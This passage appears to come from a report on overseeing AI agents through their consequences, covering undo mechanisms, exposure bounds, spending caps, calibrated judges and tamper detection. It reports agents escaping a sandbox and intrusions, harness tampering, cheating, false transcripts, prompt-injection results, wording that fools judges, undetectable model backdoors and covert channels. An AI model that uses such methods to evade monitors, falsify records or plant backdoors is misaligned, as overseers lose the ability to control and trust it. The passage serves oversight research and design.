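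Mohammadi and colleagues tested seven arrangements on 500 emails that should not have been sent, for example because a step had failed or the agent had abandoned the plan. With no protection, all 500 went out. Compensation alone let 400 through, and restoring the agent from a saved checkpoint let 200 through. Atomix stopped all of them and still delivered 500 valid emails. Two older methods did equally well after programmers had written special code for the email tool. When the researchers deliberately gave that tool the wrong class, Atomix let 300 through, so its protection depends on someone classing each tool correctly.

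Atomix does not check whether an email should go out. If the agent completes its task normally, the system will send an email containing a customer's private data unless the overseer adds a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) includes such a check, which validates the whole task before any outside effect takes place. Outsiders can also see a reversible action before the system reverses it. For example, a hotel might turn away another guest because of a booking that the agent cancels a minute later.

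Undoing an action can itself go wrong. Suppose an overseer reverses a charge and the bank makes the refund, but the confirmation gets lost. If the overseer's software tries again, the customer receives two refunds. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of fault using two small open-weight models. The agents completed 83.5 per cent of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply trying again duplicated the action in 53.3 per cent of trials. Labelling each request, so that the service could recognise a repeat, prevented all duplicates on the three services that supported such labels. Tests with commercial models showed a similar gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

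Few agent systems offer a way to undo actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it covers.

### POLAR's search for an inverse

POLAR looks for a way back before it allows an action. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and how completely. When an agent proposes a change, the filter searches these entries for a sequence of inverse steps and gives each step $u$ a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1. An inverse that works only under some condition scores 0 unless the condition holds. A compensation loses marks for whatever it can't recover, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores 0. The score of the whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step,

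$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u),$$

and POLAR blocks the action if this is below 0.80.

Suppose undoing a proposal takes one exact step that scores 1 and one cancellation with a fee that scores 0.81. The proposal gets the lower score, 0.81, and goes ahead. If it also included an email, it would score 0. Ten such cancellations would still score 0.81, even though the company would pay ten fees, so an overseer who uses this score also needs a limit on the total cost.

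Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three simulated customer-service settings. The filter raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the models did better on airline tasks with it, but the two that had scored highest without it did worse. In the retail setting, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. An irreversible action isn't necessarily wrong, so a filter that stops such actions needs a way for someone to approve them.

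It is also unclear whether the search helped. One variant of POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so this variant blocked nearly every change, yet the average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a benefit beyond cautious blocking. They also never ran the inverse sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

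### How to class an agent's tools

An overseer can combine Waghmare and Sufi's classes with the lessons of PocketOS as follows.

1. List every route by which the agent can change something, including programming interfaces and any credentials it can reach. Class each route separately, even if two routes appear to do the same thing.
2. Write down everything that each call affects, and give the call the class of its worst effect.
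3. Treat disclosure as irreversible. This includes messages that the sender can delete later, and web requests made after the agent has read private data.
4. Put unknown calls in R4, along with calls whose arguments match no rule. Lower the class only for a form of the call that someone has described exactly and checked.
5. For each action that seems restorable, find out where the saved copy is and who can delete it. If the agent can delete it, or the same call does, the copy doesn't count. The filter should also confirm that the copy exists before it allows the action, and use the worse class if it does not.
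6. Rehearse the undo through the overseer's own access. Carry out the action in a test system, have a colleague change something nearby, and then reverse the action. Check that the colleague's change survives, and repeat the undo request to see whether it takes effect twice.
7. Time the rehearsal and add the longest delay before anyone would notice a mistake, including weekends. If the total exceeds the undo window, treat the action as irreversible.
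8. For each compensable action, state the cost of putting it right and set a budget for all such actions together.
9. Hold irreversible actions until a person approves them, unless a filter can check the relevant rule exactly.
10. Repeat the rehearsal whenever the provider changes the tool, because an update can remove an undo window as easily as Railway added one.

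## Limit how much can happen before someone intervenes

A filter often has to let through actions that may be wrong. For example, it can check that a refund is no larger than the purchase, but not whether the customer's complaint is true. The overseer may be able to accept small mistakes if someone stops the agent before they add up. Exposure is the most harm that can accumulate before an intervention takes effect.

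### The exposure formula

Suppose each action can do at most $h$ of harm, the filter lets each copy of the agent take at most $r$ actions a second, and $N$ copies are running. After the first harmful action, people need time $t_d$ to detect the problem and decide to intervene. The agent then keeps acting for a further time $t_h$ until the halt takes effect. Each copy can take at most $r(t_d+t_h)$ actions in that time. In the worst case every one of them does the full harm $h$, so the exposure $E$ satisfies

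$$E \le N\, r\,(t_d + t_h)\, h.$$

Take a single agent that makes one call a second and can spend up to 50 dollars a call. If detection takes ten minutes and the halt takes 35 seconds, the exposure in dollars is

$$1 \times 1 \times (600 + 35) \times 50 = 31{,}750.$$

With ten copies, the total is 317,500 dollars. Most of the delay is in detection, so detecting the problem in five minutes instead of ten would save 15,000 dollars per copy, while an instant halt would save only 1,750.

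The formula covers every policy only if the overseer enforces these numbers as limits. The average rate in past logs is not enough, because a different policy might act faster. A filter can easily limit the rate and the size of each payment, and it must also limit the number of copies if the agent can start new ones. Detection time is harder to limit, because no filter controls how quickly people notice a problem, and an agent with a harmful goal could choose the harms they are slowest to notice. The overseer could halt the agent every ten minutes until a reviewer has checked its record, but this limits detection time only for harms the reviewer can recognise.

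### OpenAI's detection and halt times

Detection at OpenAI in 2026 sometimes took far longer than ten minutes. In July, agents under test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents regained unintended internet access on 8 July. The alert that led to the investigation came eleven days later, on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion had ended.

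On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already flagged activity connected with the same kind of evaluation, but the staff on call investigated and advised that the run did not need to stop. The detection time $t_d$ therefore has to include the time people take to decide what an alert means. Halting every copy also took time. OpenAI began containment on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

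OpenAI then set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Both periods start after the activity has begun. In September, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox and had run for two and a half hours.

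OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every research workload that runs a model, and it is built to stop their output if it fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time spent detecting the problem or deciding what to do. Stopping a model's output also does not undo what it has already done.

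OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the same limit. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI also states in that document that the system automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet, so nobody has to spend 30 minutes deciding in that case.

The delay makes a large difference to the exposure of the agent that spends 50 dollars a second:

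| Time until the agent stops | Exposure in dollars |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes to detect, 35 seconds to halt | 31,750 |
| Two periods of 30 minutes, 35 seconds to halt | 181,750 |
| Two and a half hours | 450,000 |
| Eleven days | 47.5 million |

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that read a model's activations, so it does not ignore the model's internals. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A business that rents a model and sees only its actions may not detect problems as quickly as OpenAI.

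### A cap on the total

The overseer can cap total spending so that the maximum loss doesn't depend on how long it takes someone to notice a problem. If the filter refuses any payment that would bring the total above 5,000 dollars, the example agent reaches the cap after 100 calls, or 100 seconds. It can lose no more than 5,000 dollars, whether someone notices after ten minutes or eleven days.

The filter has to count payments it has approved but the bank has not yet made. Suppose ten copies share the 5,000-dollar cap and have already spent 4,950 dollars. If each requests 50 dollars at the same moment and the filter compares each request with the old total, it will approve all ten, and the total will reach 5,450. The filter must add each approved payment to the total before it checks the next request. If each copy instead has its own 5,000-dollar cap, the ten together can lose 50,000.

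If a spending cap renews automatically, the possible loss again depends on how long it takes someone to intervene. With a daily cap of 5,000 dollars, an agent could lose 55,000 dollars in eleven days. The overseer can avoid this by requiring a person to review the payments before the allowance is renewed.

The cap also has to be high enough for ordinary work. A shop that normally refunds $20,000 a day needs a daily cap of at least that much, and a harmful policy could misuse all of it. The cap is therefore most useful when legitimate spending is small compared with the loss the company could bear.

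### Knight Capital and pre-trade limits

Stockbrokers faced the problem of fast automated actions long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent faulty orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than 460 million dollars. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

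A technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers. An old program on that server was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but years earlier Knight had moved the function that kept count and had not retested the program. The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second.

The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate they grew, these positions would have passed the limit in less than a second.

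Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight stayed connected to the market while its staff looked for the fault. One attempted repair made things worse by activating the old program on the other seven servers.

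A quick halt would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. The loss averaged about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes, so if a halt had taken 35 seconds, Knight would still have lost about $6 million after someone decided to stop. Knight also had a limit on the price of individual orders, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, and it would not have limited the number of orders.

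US rules already required a better control. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

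Knight had carried out such reviews. Its first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The case shows what can happen without an automatic cap, but not how well caps work at firms that have them. Trading is also unusually easy to cap because every order has a quantity and a market price, while an overseer has no similar numbers for capping the harm from misleading emails.

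### When harms do not simply add up

The exposure formula works only if the harm from one action has a known upper limit. PocketOS lost its live database and its backups to a single call, so halting the agent ten seconds later would have saved nothing. Rate limits and fast halts do not help with such actions, so the filter has to block them or hold them for approval.

An action's harm may also depend on what came before it. A company might absorb 100 wrong refunds of 50 dollars each, but if the next one leaves it unable to pay wages, that refund does far more than 50 dollars of harm. At Knight, the faulty orders helped to move prices, so earlier orders could make later ones more costly. In 37 stocks, the faulty orders made up more than half the trading, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

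Let $G(n)$ be the most harm that $n$ actions can do together. The exposure is then

$$E \le G\big(N\,r\,(t_d+t_h)\big),$$

which is the same as the simpler formula only if $G(n)$ is at most $nh$. If $G$ rises steeply after some number of actions, the overseer should set the cap below that number.

Copies of an agent can combine their actions in the same way. If one copy publishes a list of patient numbers with diagnoses and another publishes the same numbers with names, each list may be harmless alone, but together they reveal who has which illness. Limiting each copy separately would allow this. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents in separate runs shared information and reused one another's work. An overseer should therefore apply caps and disclosure rules to all copies together, and a halt must reach every copy.

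### Risk across many tasks

A certificate like Baheri and Wei's limits the chance of harm in one task. If the limit is 1 per cent and a company runs 1,000 tasks a day, the certificate allows

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

expected failures a day. This sum does not require the tasks to be independent, because expected numbers always add. If they are independent and each carries the full 1 per cent risk, the chance of a day with no failure is $0.99^{1000}$, or about four in 100,000. The true risk may be well below the certified limit, as it was in Baheri and Wei's grid, but the certificate alone does not justify expecting fewer than ten failures.

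Whether ten failures a day are acceptable depends on how much harm each can do. If a cap limits each failure to 50 dollars, the expected loss is at most 500 dollars a day. If each failure could expose a customer's medical history, the company would need a much lower risk per task. To expect only one failure a year, it would need a risk of about 2.7 in a million per task. As with other very low limits, it would take years to collect enough logs to prove the risk was that low.

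Multiplying the risk by the number of tasks is also valid only if every task starts from a state the certificate covers. If one task leaves a permission switched on, the next may start in a more dangerous state. When tasks run at the same time, one agent can change the environment after another has checked it but before the other acts. The overseer can reset the environment after each task and isolate simultaneous tasks, or include the other agents' actions in the environment model.

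Pausing all the agents after the first failure helps only if someone notices it quickly. If confirming a failure takes a day, about ten more may happen in the meantime.

### Limiting the length of autonomous runs

All these limits require the overseer to quantify the harm. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), a position paper about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, proposes a limit for cases in which nobody can do that. Osogami argues that nobody knows exactly what would trigger such events, so an overseer cannot list the dangerous states or observe whether the world is approaching one. An agent's actions are easier to list and count because its designers choose which ones are available.

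The designers first exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves. In its simplest form, the proposal then limits how many of the remaining actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators would treat sequences of $T$ actions as low risk and allow them once there is enough evidence that every sequence of $T-1$ actions has very low risk from any starting state. Developers would submit a description of the available actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for shorter sequences. If several agents work together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

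Some experience supports limiting long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they are persistent. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored access.

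The step from $T-1$ to $T$ is the weak point in Osogami's argument. Suppose an agent can defraud a company by creating a supplier, approving an invoice and paying it. No sequence of two actions loses any money, but a sequence of three can empty the account. In terms of Baheri and Wei's recursion, the worst-case risk is 0 for two actions and can be 1 for three. Evidence about shorter sequences limits the risk of a longer one only if there is some further reason to think that one more action changes little. Testing every shorter sequence is also impractical, since six tools allow about 60 million sequences of ten calls, even ignoring the different arguments each call can take.

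Osogami acknowledges that length is "not a direct proxy for risk" and argues that the number of dangerous sequences grows as longer ones become possible. That is true, but a short sequence can still be among the worst, as at PocketOS, where one deletion call was enough. Osogami could reply that designers should have excluded that call, and that an agent is not ready for deployment if nobody can show that its individual actions are safe. But coding agents routinely delete test databases, and the same call is disastrous on a live one. Excluding the call only for live databases requires observing the state, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

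The limit also depends on what counts as one action. A coding agent might write a script that sends 10,000 emails and run it with a single call. Osogami suggests counting only actions with real effects outside the agent, but does not specify which actions those should be. Counting this way would also keep the limit from stopping an agent that harmlessly reads a thermometer every minute.

Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut down at the limit, perhaps because its objective rewards doing so. An overseer who ignores the agent's internals cannot rely on this and needs a filter that counts the actions. A limit of $T$ actions then bounds the total harm at $Th$, but only if each action can do at most $h$. For example, 100 calls of up to 50 dollars each can spend at most 5,000 dollars, the same as the spending cap.

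When an agent reaches its limit, Osogami would let it consult a person and continue under careful supervision. If that person then approves another autonomous run, the count restarts at zero, but the effects of the agent's earlier actions remain. The agent that created a false supplier and approved its invoice in one run needs only to make the payment in the next. The reviewer therefore has to check what the agent has already changed as well as what it plans to do.

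## Check that the overseer sees what has happened

A spending cap of 5,000 dollars limits a company's loss only if the filter's running total matches the money that has left the account. Every filter relies on a record like this, and the proofs that the filter works assume the record is right.

Suppose an agent controls the temperature of a vaccine store. The vaccines spoil if they freeze or get warmer than 8°C. The overseer could fail to see the damage for any of these reasons:

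- Nobody measures the state: the only thermometer is by the door, and the vaccines at the back are freezing.
- The measurement is wrong: the thermometer has stuck at 5°C while the store warms up.
- The effect appears later or elsewhere: the vaccines spoiled before they left the store, and the first sign is an outbreak in another city months later.

A thermometer at the back would fill the gap in coverage, and a second one by the door would expose the stuck reading. Neither would help with vaccines that have already left, so the overseer also has to test a sample from each batch before it goes out.

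If the overseer can't add a missing measurement, the filter can consider every state that fits the record. Let $B_t$ be the set of those states. The filter then allows action $a$ only if

$$f(x, a, w) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in B_t \text{ and } w \in W.$$

This is the same check as for a car whose distance sensor is accurate only to within a metre. The difficulty is that the fallback must also work in every state in $B_t$. When the store's only thermometer fails, the vaccines may be close to freezing and need heat, or close to 8°C and need cooling. An overseer who could tell these states apart could deal with either, but there may be no single action safe in both.

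### Judgements of meaning

Some rules depend on facts that no instrument records, such as whether an email contains private data. The theorem about which rules a filter can enforce exactly assumes that such facts are known. In practice, a judge, usually a language model, reads each proposed action and scores how likely it is to break the rule. The filter blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. A miss is a violation that the filter lets through, and a false block is a legitimate action that it stops.

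Ray's Theorem 2 describes the best possible tradeoff between these errors. Let $I$ be the information the judge receives. For each miss rate $\beta$, $\text{roc}_I(\beta)$ is the lowest false-block rate that any rule using only $I$ can achieve, however many judges the rule combines.

Suppose a judge gives one of three answers about each email:

| Judge's answer | Share of violating emails | Share of legitimate emails | Ratio |
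|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 70% | 3% | 23 |
| Doubtful | 25% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Clean | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

The best rule blocks emails whose answers have the highest ratios first, because this stops the most violations for each legitimate email blocked. If the filter blocks only emails marked "violation", it misses 30 per cent of violations and blocks 3 per cent of legitimate emails. If it also blocks those marked "doubtful", it misses 5 per cent of violations and blocks 20 per cent of legitimate emails. Blocking a random half of the doubtful emails gives rates halfway between, at 17.5 and 11.5 per cent. The filter would have to block every email to miss no violations.

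More information can lower this limit for the best possible rule but never raise it, because the rule doesn't have to use what was added. A particular judge may still do worse when it has more to read.

Ray tested one kind of extra information, the source of the instruction, on 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair were identical, but one was requested by the user and the other by an untrusted source, such as a web page. A judge given only the call cannot tell them apart, so it can do no better than 50 per cent. When Ray included the source, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. Smaller judges gained little or nothing from the source. One with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1 per cent, and one with half a billion stayed at 50.

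### What calibration guarantees

An overseer still has to choose the threshold. Ray's Theorem 4 does this with $n$ examples of actions that break the rule. To keep the chance of a violation during a task of $H$ steps at or below $\delta$, the overseer ranks the examples by score and sets the threshold at the score in position

$$\left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor,$$

counting from the lowest. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the judge works or how its scores are distributed. It is an average over many possible sets of examples and many tasks, so one unlucky set can give a threshold that is too high.

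If the position comes out as zero, the filter must block everything. Suppose there are 17 examples, the task has one step, and the permitted risk is 5 per cent. If the next violation is of the same kind as the examples, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 18, so the chance that it scores lowest is 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent. Even a threshold at the lowest score seen so far therefore cannot keep the risk within the limit. With 19 examples, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and that threshold is just good enough. A task of 20 steps would need 399 examples, because each step gets only a twentieth of the permitted risk. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the risk between steps, but the example tasks must then resemble the real ones as a whole.

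The condition that future violations resemble the calibration examples matters most for consequence-only oversight. The agent's policy determines which violations reach the judge. An agent that looks for wordings that make the judge underrate a violation will produce violations unlike the examples, and the guarantee will not cover them. A calibrated judge's bound, unlike a spending cap's, therefore does not hold for every policy.

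Ray's Theorem 5 extends the guarantee to an adversary who can change what the judge reads. If such changes raise the chance of a miss by at most $\eta$ at each step, the chance of a violation during a task of $H$ steps is at most $\delta + H\eta$. With $\eta$ at 5 per cent and 20 steps, $H\eta$ alone reaches 100 per cent. An overseer would also need a proven upper bound on $\eta$, and testing a few attacks can give only a lower bound.

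### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray gave 23 judges, from small open-weight models to Claude Opus 4.5, the same 132 instructions from a public benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The usual measure of a judge is the chance that it scores a random violation above a random legitimate item, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

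When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5 per cent of violations, all 23 filters blocked everything. This result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy, because each calibration used only half of the 35 violations. That is too few for a 5 per cent target, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything.

The looser targets are more informative. With a target of 10 per cent, a filter using the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate requests. With a target of 20 per cent, it missed about 14 per cent of violations, but with so few examples the true figure could have been as high as 26 per cent. Across all 23 judges and four targets, 24 of the 92 filters blocked everything. Another 26 met their target with statistical confidence, and the other 42 met it on average, but too uncertainly to be sure.

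These instructions came without the surrounding conversation, so judging them was probably harder than it would be in a real deployment. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a filter with a 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6.4 per cent of violations and blocked only 3 per cent of legitimate calls. But a small change to the text that judges read raised the miss rates of eight out of 11 by 20 to 60 percentage points.

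### Why blocking changes the next proposal

Ray uses two imaginary systems to prove that logs made without a filter can be misleading. In each system the agent makes two proposals, and the first may be a violation. If the first is allowed, the second is always harmless, so logs made without a filter look the same for both systems. If a filter blocks the first, the second is harmless in one system but may be a violation in the other. An overseer who wants no violations has to block again in only one of the systems, but cannot tell from the logs which one.

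Ray then ran a real agent, built on a small open-weight model, through 949 tasks in which attackers had planted instructions. Without a filter, 45 attacks succeeded. With a filter that used a 3-billion-parameter judge, only four did. But that filter blocked 78 per cent of tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In one group of office tasks, it blocked 85 per cent of calls, although no attack succeeded there even without it. A second filter, with a larger judge and a higher threshold, blocked only 12 per cent of calls. Thirty attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

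In a rerun of 389 of these tasks, five attacks succeeded only with the stricter filter and 34 only without it. For the lighter filter, the counts were 22 and 29. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a filter to the agent taking a different path after a refusal. Some may be due to random variation, since the number of successful attacks without a filter fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs. Either way, the overseer has to measure both missed attacks and completed work with the filter running.

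### The guarded vault

Measurements become less trustworthy when an agent searches for actions that produce good readings. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. People judge which predicted picture looks best, and the AI carries out the plan that led to it.

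Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it but leave the camera showing a diamond. The two pictures are identical, so people rate the plans equally. If faking the picture is easier than stopping the thief, the search may well select a plan that fakes it, even if nothing in the AI aims to deceive anyone.

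Adding a margin for sensor error does not solve this, because a tampered camera can show a completely false scene. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. They would rather get the AI to report what it has worked out about events off camera, which means the overseer would no longer be looking only at consequences.

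### Research on tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into a test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They generated short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a simulated vault, followed by three measurements of whether the diamond is still there. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements indicate that it is still there. A detector has to distinguish these from programs in which the diamond is safe, without having the true answers during training.

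Four techniques beat simple baselines on the vault, although the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. In a more realistic test, on code that passed its test cases but was wrong, no technique came close. Most of the techniques read a model's activations, so an overseer who ignores internals could not use them. Such an overseer can still use one of the ideas behind them, which is that a failed attempt at tampering often leaves measurements that conflict. A filter should therefore treat a conflict as a reason to stop rather than simply take the majority reading.

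More recent work has looked for tampering by real agents. Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software that runs the model's tools, keeps its memory and scores its results. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, studied edits that corrupt this process, for example by raising the recorded score without improving the agent. They had a language model audit the published runs of five such systems, and it flagged between 18.3 and 84.6 per cent of iterations, depending on the system.

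Those figures are the auditor's findings, which nobody has confirmed individually. In a test with planted examples, the same auditor found 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of harmless edits. The definition also includes careless mistakes, because it doesn't depend on intent. Even so, the test is encouraging for consequence-only oversight, because the auditor read only the code and the changes to it. *CheatBench* (2026) likewise finds that current agents often cheat across ten categories of task, and that the measured rate depends partly on the grader's behaviour and the tools the agent may use.

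Detectors may do worse against a model that resists them. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that researchers had tested earlier techniques for recovering what a model conceals only on models not built to resist them.

### Who writes the record

An overseer often learns what an agent did from a transcript of its tool calls. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some transcripts from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI did not match what the agents had done.

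*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, found little reporting of records that reveal later changes or carry proof of where they came from. The survey separates how a record was produced from how well it is protected against modification. An overseer needs to check both, because a log that nobody can alter is still useless if the agent wrote false entries in it. The safest source is usually the service that carried out the action. For example, a filter that enforces a spending cap should compare its own total with the bank's statement.

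The overseer may also be wrong about which activity the records cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees so that they can check this. In March 2026 a staff member from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The paper recommends running such assessments continuously, because a company's internal systems keep changing. A small firm could apply the same idea by asking someone who did not build the filter to perform a harmless action through each tool and check that it appears in the record.

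### Harms carried in content

A complete and accurate record can still fail to reveal a harm. If an agent emails a customer bad medical advice, the filter has every word of the email, but the harm depends on what the words mean and what the customer does next. Code may contain a fault that appears only on a certain date. Training data may change the behavior of a model that is later trained on it.

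Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) examines a version of this problem, in which a customer wants someone else's program to process confidential data without leaking it. Even if the program's access to files and messages is blocked, it could encode the data in the bill that its owner has to receive. It could also signal the data by varying how heavily it uses the computer, which other users can observe. Lampson called a route like this second one, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

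An overseer can limit how much information passes through a channel without judging what the information means. An agent that may only answer "approve" or "decline" conveys at most one bit per answer, provided that outsiders cannot learn anything from the timing. A thousand answers carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as a short text message. This limit holds whatever policy the agent follows, but it does not limit harm, because a single bit can reveal whether a company will accept a takeover bid.

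For code and trained models, a theorem shows how little testing can rule out. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir consider a classifier $f$, such as one that approves loans. A dishonest developer makes a second version, $\tilde f$, that behaves differently only on inputs containing a digital signature made with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a small change to an application and obtain the answer they want. Let $T$ be any test that takes a practical amount of time, submits inputs and reads the answers. Then

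$$\big|\Pr[T^{f} = 1] - \Pr[T^{\tilde f} = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $T = 1$ means that the test reports a backdoor, and $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter in practice. To find an input on which the two versions differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

Someone who read the code of $\tilde f$ might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and her co-authors prove that, for certain training methods and under a further cryptographic assumption, even a person with the complete trained model cannot detect the backdoor. The theorem shows what a dishonest developer could do, not that AI agents do it. But a bound that covers every policy must also cover a policy of planting such a backdoor, so an overseer who accepts a trained model from an agent cannot obtain that bound by testing the model.

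Training data raises a similar problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model trained on it.

### Persuasion, open and covert

Persuasion is a harm of this kind that researchers have measured directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI by 5.9 points more. The AI was also roughly three times as effective at raising real donations to charity.

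In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued against its users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. Over the eight weeks, their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069). A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much.

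The two results are consistent if persuasion works mainly in conversations focused on it. That would help an overseer, because a judge can recognise a sustained argument for a donation more easily than a slight slant across hundreds of ordinary replies. But the covert experiment tested one policy question, and users who rarely raised it heard few arguments. A small average effect could also matter if one system talks to millions of people.

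Open persuasion is a more immediate concern for the overseer's safeguards, because an agent that asks a person to approve an irreversible action can use the request to argue for it. The filter should therefore write the request itself, using facts from trusted records: the amount, the recipient and what the agent has already changed, for example. The overseer can put the agent's explanation in a separate field or leave it out.

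### Independent sensors and random checks

Several sensors are much better than one if they fail independently. If each of three sensors is wrong 1 per cent of the time, all three are wrong only once in a million readings. But suppose all three send their readings through the same computer, which corrupts them one time in 1,000. The chance that all three are wrong is then about one in 1,000, and a fourth sensor on that computer would hardly reduce it.

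An agent can also deliberately make several sensors fail together, so the overseer should ask which sensors a single action could affect. A delivery agent's status page and its daily summary may both come from a database that the agent can edit, in which case they are no better than one source. A signature that the customer gives directly to the warehouse is independent of both.

Random checks can help when permanent sensors would cost too much. Suppose an agent's record lists 10,000 deliveries, and after the record is final a person picks 59 at random and visits the addresses. If at least 5 per cent of the entries are false, the chance that all 59 turn out to be true is at most

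$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

This holds for every policy, as long as the agent cannot predict the choice, change the record afterwards or influence what the visitor finds. The check would probably miss a single false entry, so it suits harms that are serious only in large numbers.

### Outputs with checkable proofs

For some kinds of content, the overseer can require the agent to supply a proof with its work. A small, trusted program then checks each step, as in NASA's proofs about drones. The program accepts only valid proofs, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is honest. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one.

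Proofs can rule out behavior that tests miss because they cover every possible input. If an agent must prove that its program never writes outside a certain folder, a hidden signature check that unlocks such a write would make the proof impossible. Rejecting any program without a valid proof is a simple safety property that a filter can enforce.

The proof covers only what the overseer has specified. A program that provably sorts a list of customers might still send the list to someone else, unless the specification also forbids network access. Loan decisions are harder, because nobody can write down the correct answer for every applicant. The overseer can require a proof of a narrower property, for example that a higher income never reduces an applicant's chances, but this would not exclude every backdoor. For medical advice or an essay, there is usually no suitable property to prove.

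### Delayed release

An overseer can also hold content back until its effects have had time to appear. For example, a company can run an agent's code in a test environment, then release it to a few users before everyone else. Like the undo window for deleted files, the delay helps only with harms that appear before it ends, and those harms must also appear under test conditions.

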